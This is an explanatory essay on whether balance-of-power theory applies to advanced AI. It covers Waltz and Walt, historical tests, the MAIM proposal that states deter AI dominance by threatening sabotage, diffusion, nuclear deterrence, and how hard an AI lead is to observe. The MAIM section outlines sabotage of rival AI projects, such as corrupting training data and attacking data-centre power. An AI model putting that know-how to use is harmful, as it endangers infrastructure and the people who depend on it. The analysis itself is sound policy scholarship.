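# Limits of applying balance-of-power theory to advanced AI

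## What balance-of-power theory claims and what it assumes

Balance-of-power theory is a body of thought in international relations about how states behave when one of them grows strong enough to dominate the rest. Its best-known prediction is that the others will resist by arming themselves or forming alliances, and that this will keep any single state from ruling the system. Scholars developed the theory mainly to explain why no one managed to conquer modern Europe. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to consider what would happen if one state pulled far ahead in AI systems that could transform military and economic power. Some expect that state's rivals to respond as European states did to Napoleon, while others doubt that the conditions behind that response would still exist.

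In 1953 the political scientist Ernst Haas counted eight definitions of "balance of power" (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007, *The Balance of Power in World History*). Much of the confusion about the phrase comes from using it both for any distribution of power among states and for an equilibrium in which no state is strong enough to dominate. Balance-of-power theory tries to explain how that equilibrium comes about.

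### Anarchy, balancing and the alternatives

The most influential modern version is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz starts from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above states. A state cannot count on anyone to protect it or be sure what its neighbours intend, so it has to provide for its own security, which Waltz calls self-help. When one state becomes much stronger than the others, they have reason to worry even if it is friendly, because its intentions may change while its armies remain. The balance is a by-product of each state trying to survive, so no state has to want it.

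Balancing means acting to offset a stronger state's power, and Waltz distinguishes two forms. In internal balancing, a state builds up its own strength by raising armies, mobilising its economy, or copying the stronger state's weapons and institutions. In external balancing, it forms alliances. Balancing during the Cold War was mostly internal, since no third great power could have shifted the balance between the superpowers. *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American military restraint, describes how the Soviet Union could put more troops into Europe and the United States responded with technology, above all nuclear weapons.

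Instead of balancing against a stronger or more threatening state, other states may bandwagon or pass the buck. Bandwagoning is siding with that state. A weak country next to a much stronger one may see no alternative, but Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), drew attention to states that join the stronger side for a share of the gains. Buck-passing is leaving others to oppose the threat. It tempts states because security against a would-be hegemon (a state seeking to dominate the others) is a collective good: if a coalition stops the hegemon, every threatened state benefits, including those that contributed nothing. Geography also affects the choice. A neighbour of the rising power is its most likely victim and can defend itself close to home, while a distant state has to move its forces farther and can hope that the neighbours will do the fighting.

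Theorists also classify systems by their polarity, the number of great powers in them. A multipolar system has several great powers, a bipolar system has two, and a unipolar system has one state that is far stronger than any other. Waltz considered unipolar systems unstable and called American predominance after the Cold War "unnatural".

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt revised the theory by arguing that states balance against threats, and that power is only one part of a threat. Distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions also matter. Walt's version accounts for cases that are hard to explain by power alone, such as European states allying with the United States against a weaker but much closer Soviet Union. It also makes prediction harder, because an analyst can look up the size of a state's economy but has to judge how threatening the state appears to its neighbors.

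### Balancing and balance

Waltz's theory links balancing, a behavior of states, to balance, a condition of the system they form. Writers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other, but Kaufman and colleagues separate the theory into two claims. The first is that states tend to respond to a threat of hegemony mainly by balancing. The second is that, as a result, most systems have two or more great powers of comparable strength most of the time.

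The claim that states try to balance against powerful rivals and the claim that power tends to stay balanced can each fail without the other. States may try as hard as they can to balance a rival and still lose. Power may also stay balanced for reasons that have little to do with any state's strategy. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe's equilibrium survived because new powers on its edges, Russia and later the United States, kept entering the contest. The distinction matters for AI. Evidence that governments are spending heavily on the technology because a rival leads would support the claim about behaviour, but it would leave open whether the spending is enough to balance the rival.

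### What the historical tests found

The usual evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from European history. Defense Priorities lists the standard failed hegemons, each of which lost to a coalition: the Habsburgs, France under the Bourbons and under Napoleon, Imperial Germany and Nazi Germany. Waltz made a broader claim in 1993, writing that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

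Kaufman and colleagues objected that scholars had built the theory to explain modern Europe, so European evidence could not show that it held elsewhere. In their book, they therefore use eight cases from other places and times, ranging from the Assyrian empire of 900 to 600 BCE to East Asia between 1300 and 1900 CE. The others include Persia and the Greek city-states, the rise of Rome, ancient India and ancient China. The contributors looked separately at the resulting distribution of power and at whether states had tried to balance. They classed a system as hierarchic once one unit dominated most of it politically and militarily. The editors then compared the results with a larger quantitative database covering most of known international history.

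In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) found no general tendency toward balance, and hegemony was repeatedly the outcome in the cases they studied. In a related book, the editors describe several mechanisms that work against balance. Threatened states leave it to others to resist, or disagree about which rising power is dangerous. The expanding state buys off some of its opponents and fights the rest separately. Powerful people in a threatened state block reforms that would strengthen it because those reforms would hurt them. Where an empire learns to administer what it conquers, each conquest helps pay for the next.

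The eight cases are enough to refute the universal version of the theory, since that takes only a few clear exceptions. But we cannot estimate a probability for the twenty-first century from so few cases, most of them empires that grew by seizing farmland.

Even in Europe the pattern has limits. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied five centuries of it in "Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999" (2005) and found that states were more likely to balance against very strong states, but did not always do so. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) summarises their earlier finding that great powers balanced systematically against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leading land powers. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that the relationship was reversed at sea. As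 power became more concentrated in the global maritime system, coalitions against the leader became rarer and smaller, while alliances with it became more common and larger. They argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Rivals might therefore see a leader in AI as more like Napoleonic France or more like Victorian Britain, depending on what it does with its advantage.

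States also balance in different ways. In *Balancing in Neorealism*, Parent and Rosato (2015) found that great powers over the past two centuries typically avoided alliances but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. Looking only for grand coalitions therefore misses most balancing.

Daniel Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University who reviewed four books on the subject in 2009, concluded that the stronger forms of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. He wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that a weak form might be consistent with it, but that this form no longer connects Waltz's mechanisms to his predictions about the system as a whole. That seems a fair reading of the record. States repeatedly face pressure to balance, but whether balancing succeeds depends on circumstances that the theory does not account for.

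### When the leader is too strong

In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the ordinary expectation, that other states push back harder against a stronger leader, holds only up to a point. Past some lead, balancing is too burdensome and its likely benefits too small for any state to attempt it, so the leader becomes freer as it becomes stronger.

Rivals can fail to balance a leader even when their combined power is greater. Suppose the leader has 50 units of power and five rivals have 12 each. Together the rivals have 60, enough in principle to balance the leader. If one stays out, the other four have only 48. If all five join but lose a quarter of their strength to quarrels and poor coordination, they have 45. Each government can work this out in advance, and each knows that the first to move will attract the leader's attention before the others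 have committed themselves. If the leader had 70 units, the rivals would fall short even if all five joined and coordinated perfectly.

The evidence was American predominance after 1991. A 2011 journal issue devoted to *World Out of Balance* summarizes the case: European defence spending had fallen since the end of the Cold War, China did not want to provoke countermeasures before it was ready, and states kept working with Washington after the invasion of Iraq. Layne, a critic of the American pursuit of primacy, describes the view that the United States is too strong for other states to balance against as widespread among scholars, and contrasts it with the Waltzian view that hegemons always eventually provoke a coalition against them.

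Several theories predict the lack of balancing against the United States after 1991, so it does not settle which of them is right. Walt would attribute it to the United States being far from most other great powers and not having tried to annex them. Levy and Thompson would explain it by the United States being a leading sea power, since states rarely combine against those. Only Brooks and Wohlforth's explanation needs a threshold of power above which balancing stops. Still, their argument fits well with the European findings. If states seldom balance against a moderately strong leader and cannot feasibly balance against an overwhelming one, they balance mainly when a leader's strength is between those levels, and how long a rising state stays in that range becomes important.

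### Four assumptions

Applying balance-of-power theory to advanced AI requires four assumptions to be true. They underlie both the general expectation that rivals will respond and specific proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

The theory assumes that rivals can estimate power, though they have never done so precisely. Defense Priorities notes that all such assessments are approximations and gives the example of an index that combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. None of these measures AI directly. Experts can disagree even about conventional strength. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth placed the United States "far, far above" every country except China, and safely above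 China. In a reply on the Cato Institute's website, Joshua Shifrinson used their preferred indicators and concluded that unipolarity was over.

Balancing also requires power to shift slowly enough for other states to respond. Building armies, forming alliances and imitating a rival all take time, often years. Waltz's theory predicts that a balance will return but not when. For most of history this omission was tolerable, since a state that lost ground could usually recover it later. If the leader's advantage compounds quickly, a late response may fail to restore the balance. A rival that foresees this may turn to preventive action, attacking or sabotaging the leader now because it expects the leader to be stronger later.

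In Waltz's account, the parties are states. Historians of older systems have had to define the parties more broadly, since tribes, city-states and confederations all fought and bargained. Kaufman and colleagues counted any body that acted autonomously in dealings between states, especially if it controlled military force. A frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, controls no army, but its servers may hold the capability that other states would want to offset.

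Finally, the theory assumes that no state is already too powerful for the others to balance. Brooks and Wohlforth describe a leader that others choose not to balance. Writers on AI consider a more extreme possibility, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world whatever the others do. Balancing against such a state would be pointless, so the theory applies only before a state gains that advantage.

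### Dafoe's research agenda

In *AI Governance* (2018), Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put most of these questions to researchers and laid out a programme for a field that barely existed. He lists several strategic conditions that AI could alter, including the security of nuclear retaliation, the balance between offence and defence, and the "volatility and predictability of the future balance of power". The last of these covers how fast the ranking of states can change and whether anyone can foresee the change.

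The agenda raises questions closely related to all four assumptions. On measurement, Dafoe names computing power, talent, data, insight and money as plausible inputs to AI progress and asks whether researchers can track them for each important company and country. He also asks how confident a leading team can be about its rivals' performance. On speed, he asks how smooth or sudden progress will be and lists mechanisms that could make it rapid. On the parties, he asks when a state should step into private research and how likely governments are to treat AI as a matter of national security before transformative systems arrive. He also discusses decisive strategic advantage, an extreme case that would be more likely if first movers had strong advantages and the technology favoured offence.

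Dafoe recommends studying the nuclear arms race, patent races, industrialisation and electrification as precedents, but also asks how they would "fail as analogies". His wording implies that each analogy fails in some way, but he does not say that it fails on balancing. In his sections on technical progress and international security, he neither sets out balance-of-power theory nor argues against it.

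Dafoe gives no verdict in his section on avoiding or ending an AI race, though he does claim that the risks of a race are probably large and that an international agency to set safety standards is almost certainly worth pursuing. He conjectures that cooperation is easier when compliance is simple to verify and when a party that is cheated is unlikely to lose its rank among the powers, for instance because defence has the advantage. He thought AI looked less promising than other fields on both counts, though he saw room for technical improvements. The rest of the section mostly lists options, from informal norms through treaties to an international body that would itself control the technology.

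Dafoe asks whether one side could form a "winning or encompassing coalition". A winning coalition would end the race by prevailing in it, and an encompassing one by including everyone, whereas states form a balancing coalition to stop someone else from prevailing. Dafoe does not predict which of these would form, or whether weaker states would combine against a leader in AI at all.

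## The case that states will balance against an AI leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will resist an AI leader. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They start from anarchy, as Waltz does, and conclude that rivals will threaten to sabotage any project that could give one state sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

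### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence could speed up all later military research, giving a state that alone controlled it a large advantage. That state might gain "subnuclear dominance", for example through a cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear deterrent intact. It might also gain a "strategic monopoly", if its AI could track submarines and mobile launchers or stop incoming missiles. The most likely route to superintelligence is an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the research on the next generation of AI. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year.

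A rival could not rely on the leader's promises either. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. Rivals would also be in danger if the leader lost control of its AI.

The argument also requires rivals to understand the danger in time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have a mandate to spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. They assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* offers two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that people contemplate preventive action when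 a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon. But neither led to an attack, and the Soviet Union and China both became nuclear powers.

Rivals also need a way to stop the project. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could interfere during the work. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI labs is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

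A state that decided to act could begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data so that the model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. If covert methods failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then strike the building itself, and in dire circumstances threaten targets unrelated to AI.

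Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government that expects all this has little reason to bid for dominance, so the threat deters it. They call this condition MAIM and believe it already exists between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections. They also want states not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit their missile defences. They intend the standoff to last only until states can agree on something easier to verify.

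### Whether sabotage is balancing

Hendrycks and Khoja describe the threat of sabotage as an effort to "maintain some balance of power". Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the sabotage itself "preventive", which is hard to reconcile with balancing. In Waltz's account, a state balances by strengthening itself with arms or allies, whereas sabotage weakens a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the word "preemption" and give the example of American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but scholars usually reserve that word for striking an enemy who is about to attack.

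A state that builds cyber forces able to disable a rival's data centres is balancing internally, much as it would be if it built missiles. Using those forces to stop the rival from becoming stronger is preventive action. The state does not need to take that action if the threat of sabotage works.

Whether we classify sabotage as balancing affects what would count as evidence for the theory. If every hostile act against a leader is balancing, the prediction that states will balance can hardly fail. If sabotage is a separate category, it could preserve a balance of power with very little balancing. That would support the claim that power tends to stay balanced, but not the claim that states balance.

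Sabotage may also work where a coalition would fail, because rivals that cannot match a leader even together may include one that can ruin a training run. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state must expect sabotage if any single rival finds its project unacceptable. A leader that has passed Brooks and Wohlforth's threshold might therefore still be vulnerable. Rivals are still tempted to engage in buck-passing, because the saboteur alone risks retaliation. Covert attacks reduce that risk, but only while the leader cannot tell who is responsible.

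### Whether the threat would deter

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, responded in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and doubted that even a credible threat would work, because a government that halted its project would lose about as much as if the project were sabotaged.

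A hypothetical example shows the force of this objection. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and its project costs 5. If sabotage succeeds 80 per cent of the time, going ahead is worth 15 on average (a 20 per cent chance of 100, minus the cost), while stopping is worth nothing. The threat deters the government only if sabotage is more than 95 per cent likely to succeed. But if the saboteur also inflicts damage worth 20 whenever it stops the project, then even at an 80 per cent success rate going ahead is worth minus 1 on average, and the government does better to stop.

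Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A rival can aim its threats at especially dangerous methods, above all intelligence recursion, to push the other side towards safer ones. A state that hardens its data centres has less to spend on research, and if it also refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it anticipated its rivals' response.

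Much of this reply supports only the weaker claim that rivals can slow a leader down. That would help them balance by giving them time to catch up, but outright deterrence probably requires threatening punishment beyond the loss of the AI project, which means threatening wider hostilities between nuclear-armed states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over activity that looks harmless. They also think either might risk nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

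Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge of coercion by arguing that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. A threat can be both defensive and coercive, and balance-of-power theory does not determine which side is in the right.

Other work by RAND researchers proposes different routes to stability. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand it. This conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only while data centres remain easy to attack.

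### Why a lead might stay within reach

Rivals have less need for sabotage if a lead erodes by itself. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives reasons to expect this in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which made many other technologies possible but were not weapons themselves. The advantage of being first with such a technology depends on how fast others can adopt it. They adopt it faster when it is cheap and when commercial demand drives its development. Railways gave armies a new way to move, but merchants wanted them too, so dense networks spread around the world and no country could easily keep an advantage in them. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, have only military uses and are expensive and complicated, so few countries can copy them.

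Horowitz left open which pattern AI would follow. If armed forces can adapt commercial systems, he expects the technology to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between them. If the most important uses come from defence research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing power, the leaders will keep more of their advantage. They could still waste it, as Britain's navy did after inventing the aircraft carrier. It used carriers to launch spotter planes for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used them as mobile airfields.

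His article covers only narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks such as playing Go, so it does not show whether superintelligence would spread the same way. A more recent article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, makes a similar case about current systems. Competitors copy AI advances, reverse-engineer them and "distil" them by training their own models on a stronger model's outputs, so a company that races ahead often speeds up those behind it. When a government organises this copying, it is internal balancing. Firms also copy for profit, so power may become more equal without any state trying to balance.

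In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that rivals could remain secure even if they never caught up. A state with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion it could not defeat, because it can destroy some of the invader's cities. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that security, an AI leader would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

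Fearon thinks even superintelligence is unlikely to give a state a disarming first strike or a perfect missile shield. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that no one could rehearse under real conditions. The weaker state could meanwhile add decoys, randomize its movements and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could also get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the leader's territory. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects states to develop countermeasures in conventional war too. In Ukraine, the growing importance of drones led both sides to invest in jamming equipment and nets.

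Fearon's argument supports only part of the defenders' case. If a nuclear arsenal is enough to ensure a state's survival, then sole control of superintelligence does not threaten every rival's survival, and the first step of the case for MAIM fails for nuclear powers. They would have less reason to sabotage the leader, or to balance against it in any way other than protecting their arsenals. Fearon remarks that the term "balance of power" meant something in the pre-nuclear world, when a state's safety depended on the size of its forces relative to its enemy's. States without nuclear weapons are still in that position unless an ally protects them.

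Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a frightened government might build a "dead hand" that launches nuclear weapons automatically, or give more people the authority to launch them. Either countermeasure would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war. They also note that nuclear threats are not credible in minor conflicts, so an AI leader could win proxy wars across the world without attacking a nuclear power's territory.

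### Aschenbrenner's forecast of an overwhelming lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a lead in superintelligence to defeat these defences. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) bases this forecast on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner believes that automated researchers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could therefore be as decisive as the coalition's, and in a very rapid takeoff a lead of months might be enough.

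He extends this to nuclear weapons. Better sensors would locate submarines, swarms of tiny drones would disable launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Fearon forecasts the opposite. Iraq is a weak guide to which of them is right, since it had no nuclear weapons and was fighting a coalition whose equipment was already in the field. Fearon stresses that a brilliant design still has to pass through factories, training and military bureaucracies. But his argument relies on today's engineering limits, and Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable.

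Aschenbrenner expects China to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understand the stakes, by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. In balance-of-power terms, he predicts that China will try to balance, and he fears both that it might succeed and what would follow if it did. He advises the United States and its allies to stay far enough ahead that China cannot succeed. Rendall and colleagues point out that this assumes China would not start a preventive war first.

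Specialists have not settled whether states will balance against an AI leader. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security figures. None of them expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would change relations between states.

### What the United States and China have done

By December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and trailed the strongest American models by some months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, ranked highest among open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The comparison probably understates the American lead, since the leading labs have stronger unreleased models.

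So far, a gap of months between American and Chinese AI fits Horowitz's scenario, in which AI spreads quickly. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models at best equal to those of second-tier American labs, and thought China could become competitive. But the gap also fits his forecast, because he argues that a lead of months could become decisive once AI takes over AI research. The present gap therefore cannot show whether rivals could catch up with a future leader.

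The United States has meanwhile acted to protect its lead. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been using such centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. *US Chip Curbs, Distillation Crackdown Threaten Chinese AI Model Development* (2026), published in *The Business Times*, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

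That is a forecast from one company, but it points to a weakness in the argument from diffusion. Part of China's progress has depended on hardware that the leader can withhold, and a state that keeps up by renting its rival's chips depends on that rival for the means to balance against it. But American policy has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington had repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions.

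China's behaviour is harder to fit to the defenders' case. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks). They found that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of a crash programme to build it. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no obvious public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

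Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives more detail, but it draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent confirmation. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a commitment to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one effort, as a serious state project would require. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but their companies spend a fraction of what American companies spend.

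The United States leads in AI and its companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, but China, its main rival, has not mobilised in response. On Walt's version of the theory, states balance against threats, and Chinese officials do not seem to see one here, so their inaction need not be a failure to balance. China's top planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that thinks of AI this way would want its factories to adopt it, and would see little reason to race for a single decisive system or to sabotage someone else's.

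Limited resources may also explain part of it. Transformer cites Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI, who argues that Chinese labs would be unwise to put everything into scale because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. That would be closer to Brooks and Wohlforth's account. The evidence also comes mostly from public documents and visible spending, so it could miss secret efforts.

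The best of the three explanations still seems to be that China does not perceive a threat, because its plans describe AI mainly as a tool for economic growth and its spending follows those plans. This leaves the theory largely untested, but it counts against the claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers. A government that does not expect superintelligence soon has little reason to threaten sabotage over it. China's view could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American belief in a race takes hold, and the November chip rule gives Beijing a new reason to think Washington intends to keep it behind.

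## Whether rivals can see an AI lead and respond in time

Even if Beijing came to regard American AI as a threat, it would still have to notice that the United States was pulling ahead and respond before the gap became too wide to close. A rival with poor intelligence may have time to do this if AI progresses slowly, but if progress is very fast, even good intelligence may not be enough.

### Why a lead is hard to see

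Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China would struggle to observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. His argument is about deterrence by sabotage, but a state that wanted to respond to a lead by building up its own AI would need much the same information.

Chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest things to watch, but Arnold thinks they are poor proxies for AI progress because new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data can matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built the model at considerably lower cost and with much less infrastructure than American frontier models, and attributed this partly to its algorithms. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior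 policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised".

DeepSeek's R1 shows that chip counts can be a misleading guide to a lab's capabilities, but it is weaker evidence that a leader could hide its lead. DeepSeek was still catching up when R1 surprised observers, and it revealed its progress itself by publishing the model. A lab trying to build a lead that rivals couldn't close would have good reason not to publish.

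Progress may also come in bursts. A lab could make a breakthrough and deploy the result before foreign intelligence services clearly understood it. Development is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some spread over several sites. He thinks China has an easier time monitoring its rival for now, because security at American labs is lax. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but would find it harder to infiltrate the companies.

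Spying can itself cause escalation. An agent who copies files to find out how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be stealing the means to get there first, and the victim cannot easily tell which the agent intended. Each side also has an incentive to spread false information that understates its progress, because looking harmless helps protect it from sabotage.

Arnold fears both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead, and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing project. Or American agencies might overlook a powerful new architecture until China already had superintelligence. Both kinds of mistake happened in the Cold War. The first Soviet atomic test came sooner than American officials expected, and in the late 1950s they overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

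Fear of missing a threat makes false alarms more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a government rates the harm from missing a real threat at 100 and the harm from a needless attack at 10, and believes an attack would work. It does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real threat is above about 9 per cent. If its rival reasons the same way, each has a further reason to strike first, which is the spiral Arnold describes.

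### Measurement with better access

Anyone can test a released model, yet testers disagree about which one is best. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. When Epoch tried both models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand, Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* But Astra came first on a different set of 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

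An AI lead is hard to see partly because AI systems are good at different things. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that an earlier version of Astra led Anthropic's best model overall but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the tests.

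A government comparing two countries would have to decide which AI abilities matter for power. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, so two governments could look at the same models and each conclude that it was ahead. Public tests also don't cover the labs' unreleased models.

Inside access helps less than one might expect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

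According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A foreign intelligence service might steal that evidence but would still have to interpret it. METR reports that much of it had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

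Anthropic's earlier statements show the same uncertainty. In the public version of an August document, the company said AI was accelerating its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that models from mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a lab can be unsure whether it has passed its own threshold, a rival government will find it hard to tell when the lab has passed a threshold the government has set.

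### How a lead could grow quickly

Dafoe lists several ways AI progress could suddenly speed up. Two of them assume that progress needs several inputs at once, as powered flight needed both wings and a good enough engine. He illustrates this with a function in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs. If two inputs are at 1 and the third is at 0, progress is 0. Raising the third to 1 then raises progress to 1, the level the other two could already support. Dafoe calls this an unjammed bottleneck.

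The same arithmetic explains what he calls an overhang, a reserve of one input that is useless until the others catch up. A country might own a vast stock of chips that run ordinary services. An algorithmic breakthrough could then let it use those chips for far more capable AI without building anything new. A rival that had counted every chip correctly could still have no warning of the change.

Dafoe's third mechanism is AI that does AI research, which in its extreme form would be an intelligence recursion. He also gives the sceptics' argument that technological progress is usually gradual, uneven and spread across many places. If that holds for AI, some important capabilities will arrive long before others, and rivals will have more time to react.

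METR's assessment is evidence that the third mechanism has begun to operate. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI. This finding supports Arnold's first point better than R1 does, because an observer who tracked only Anthropic's computing power would have missed the change.

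Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the doubling implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so effective labour must increase four- to ninefold. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, because improvements get harder to find once the easiest have been made.

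Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. That agrees with the calculation, but self-reports are a weak check on it. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

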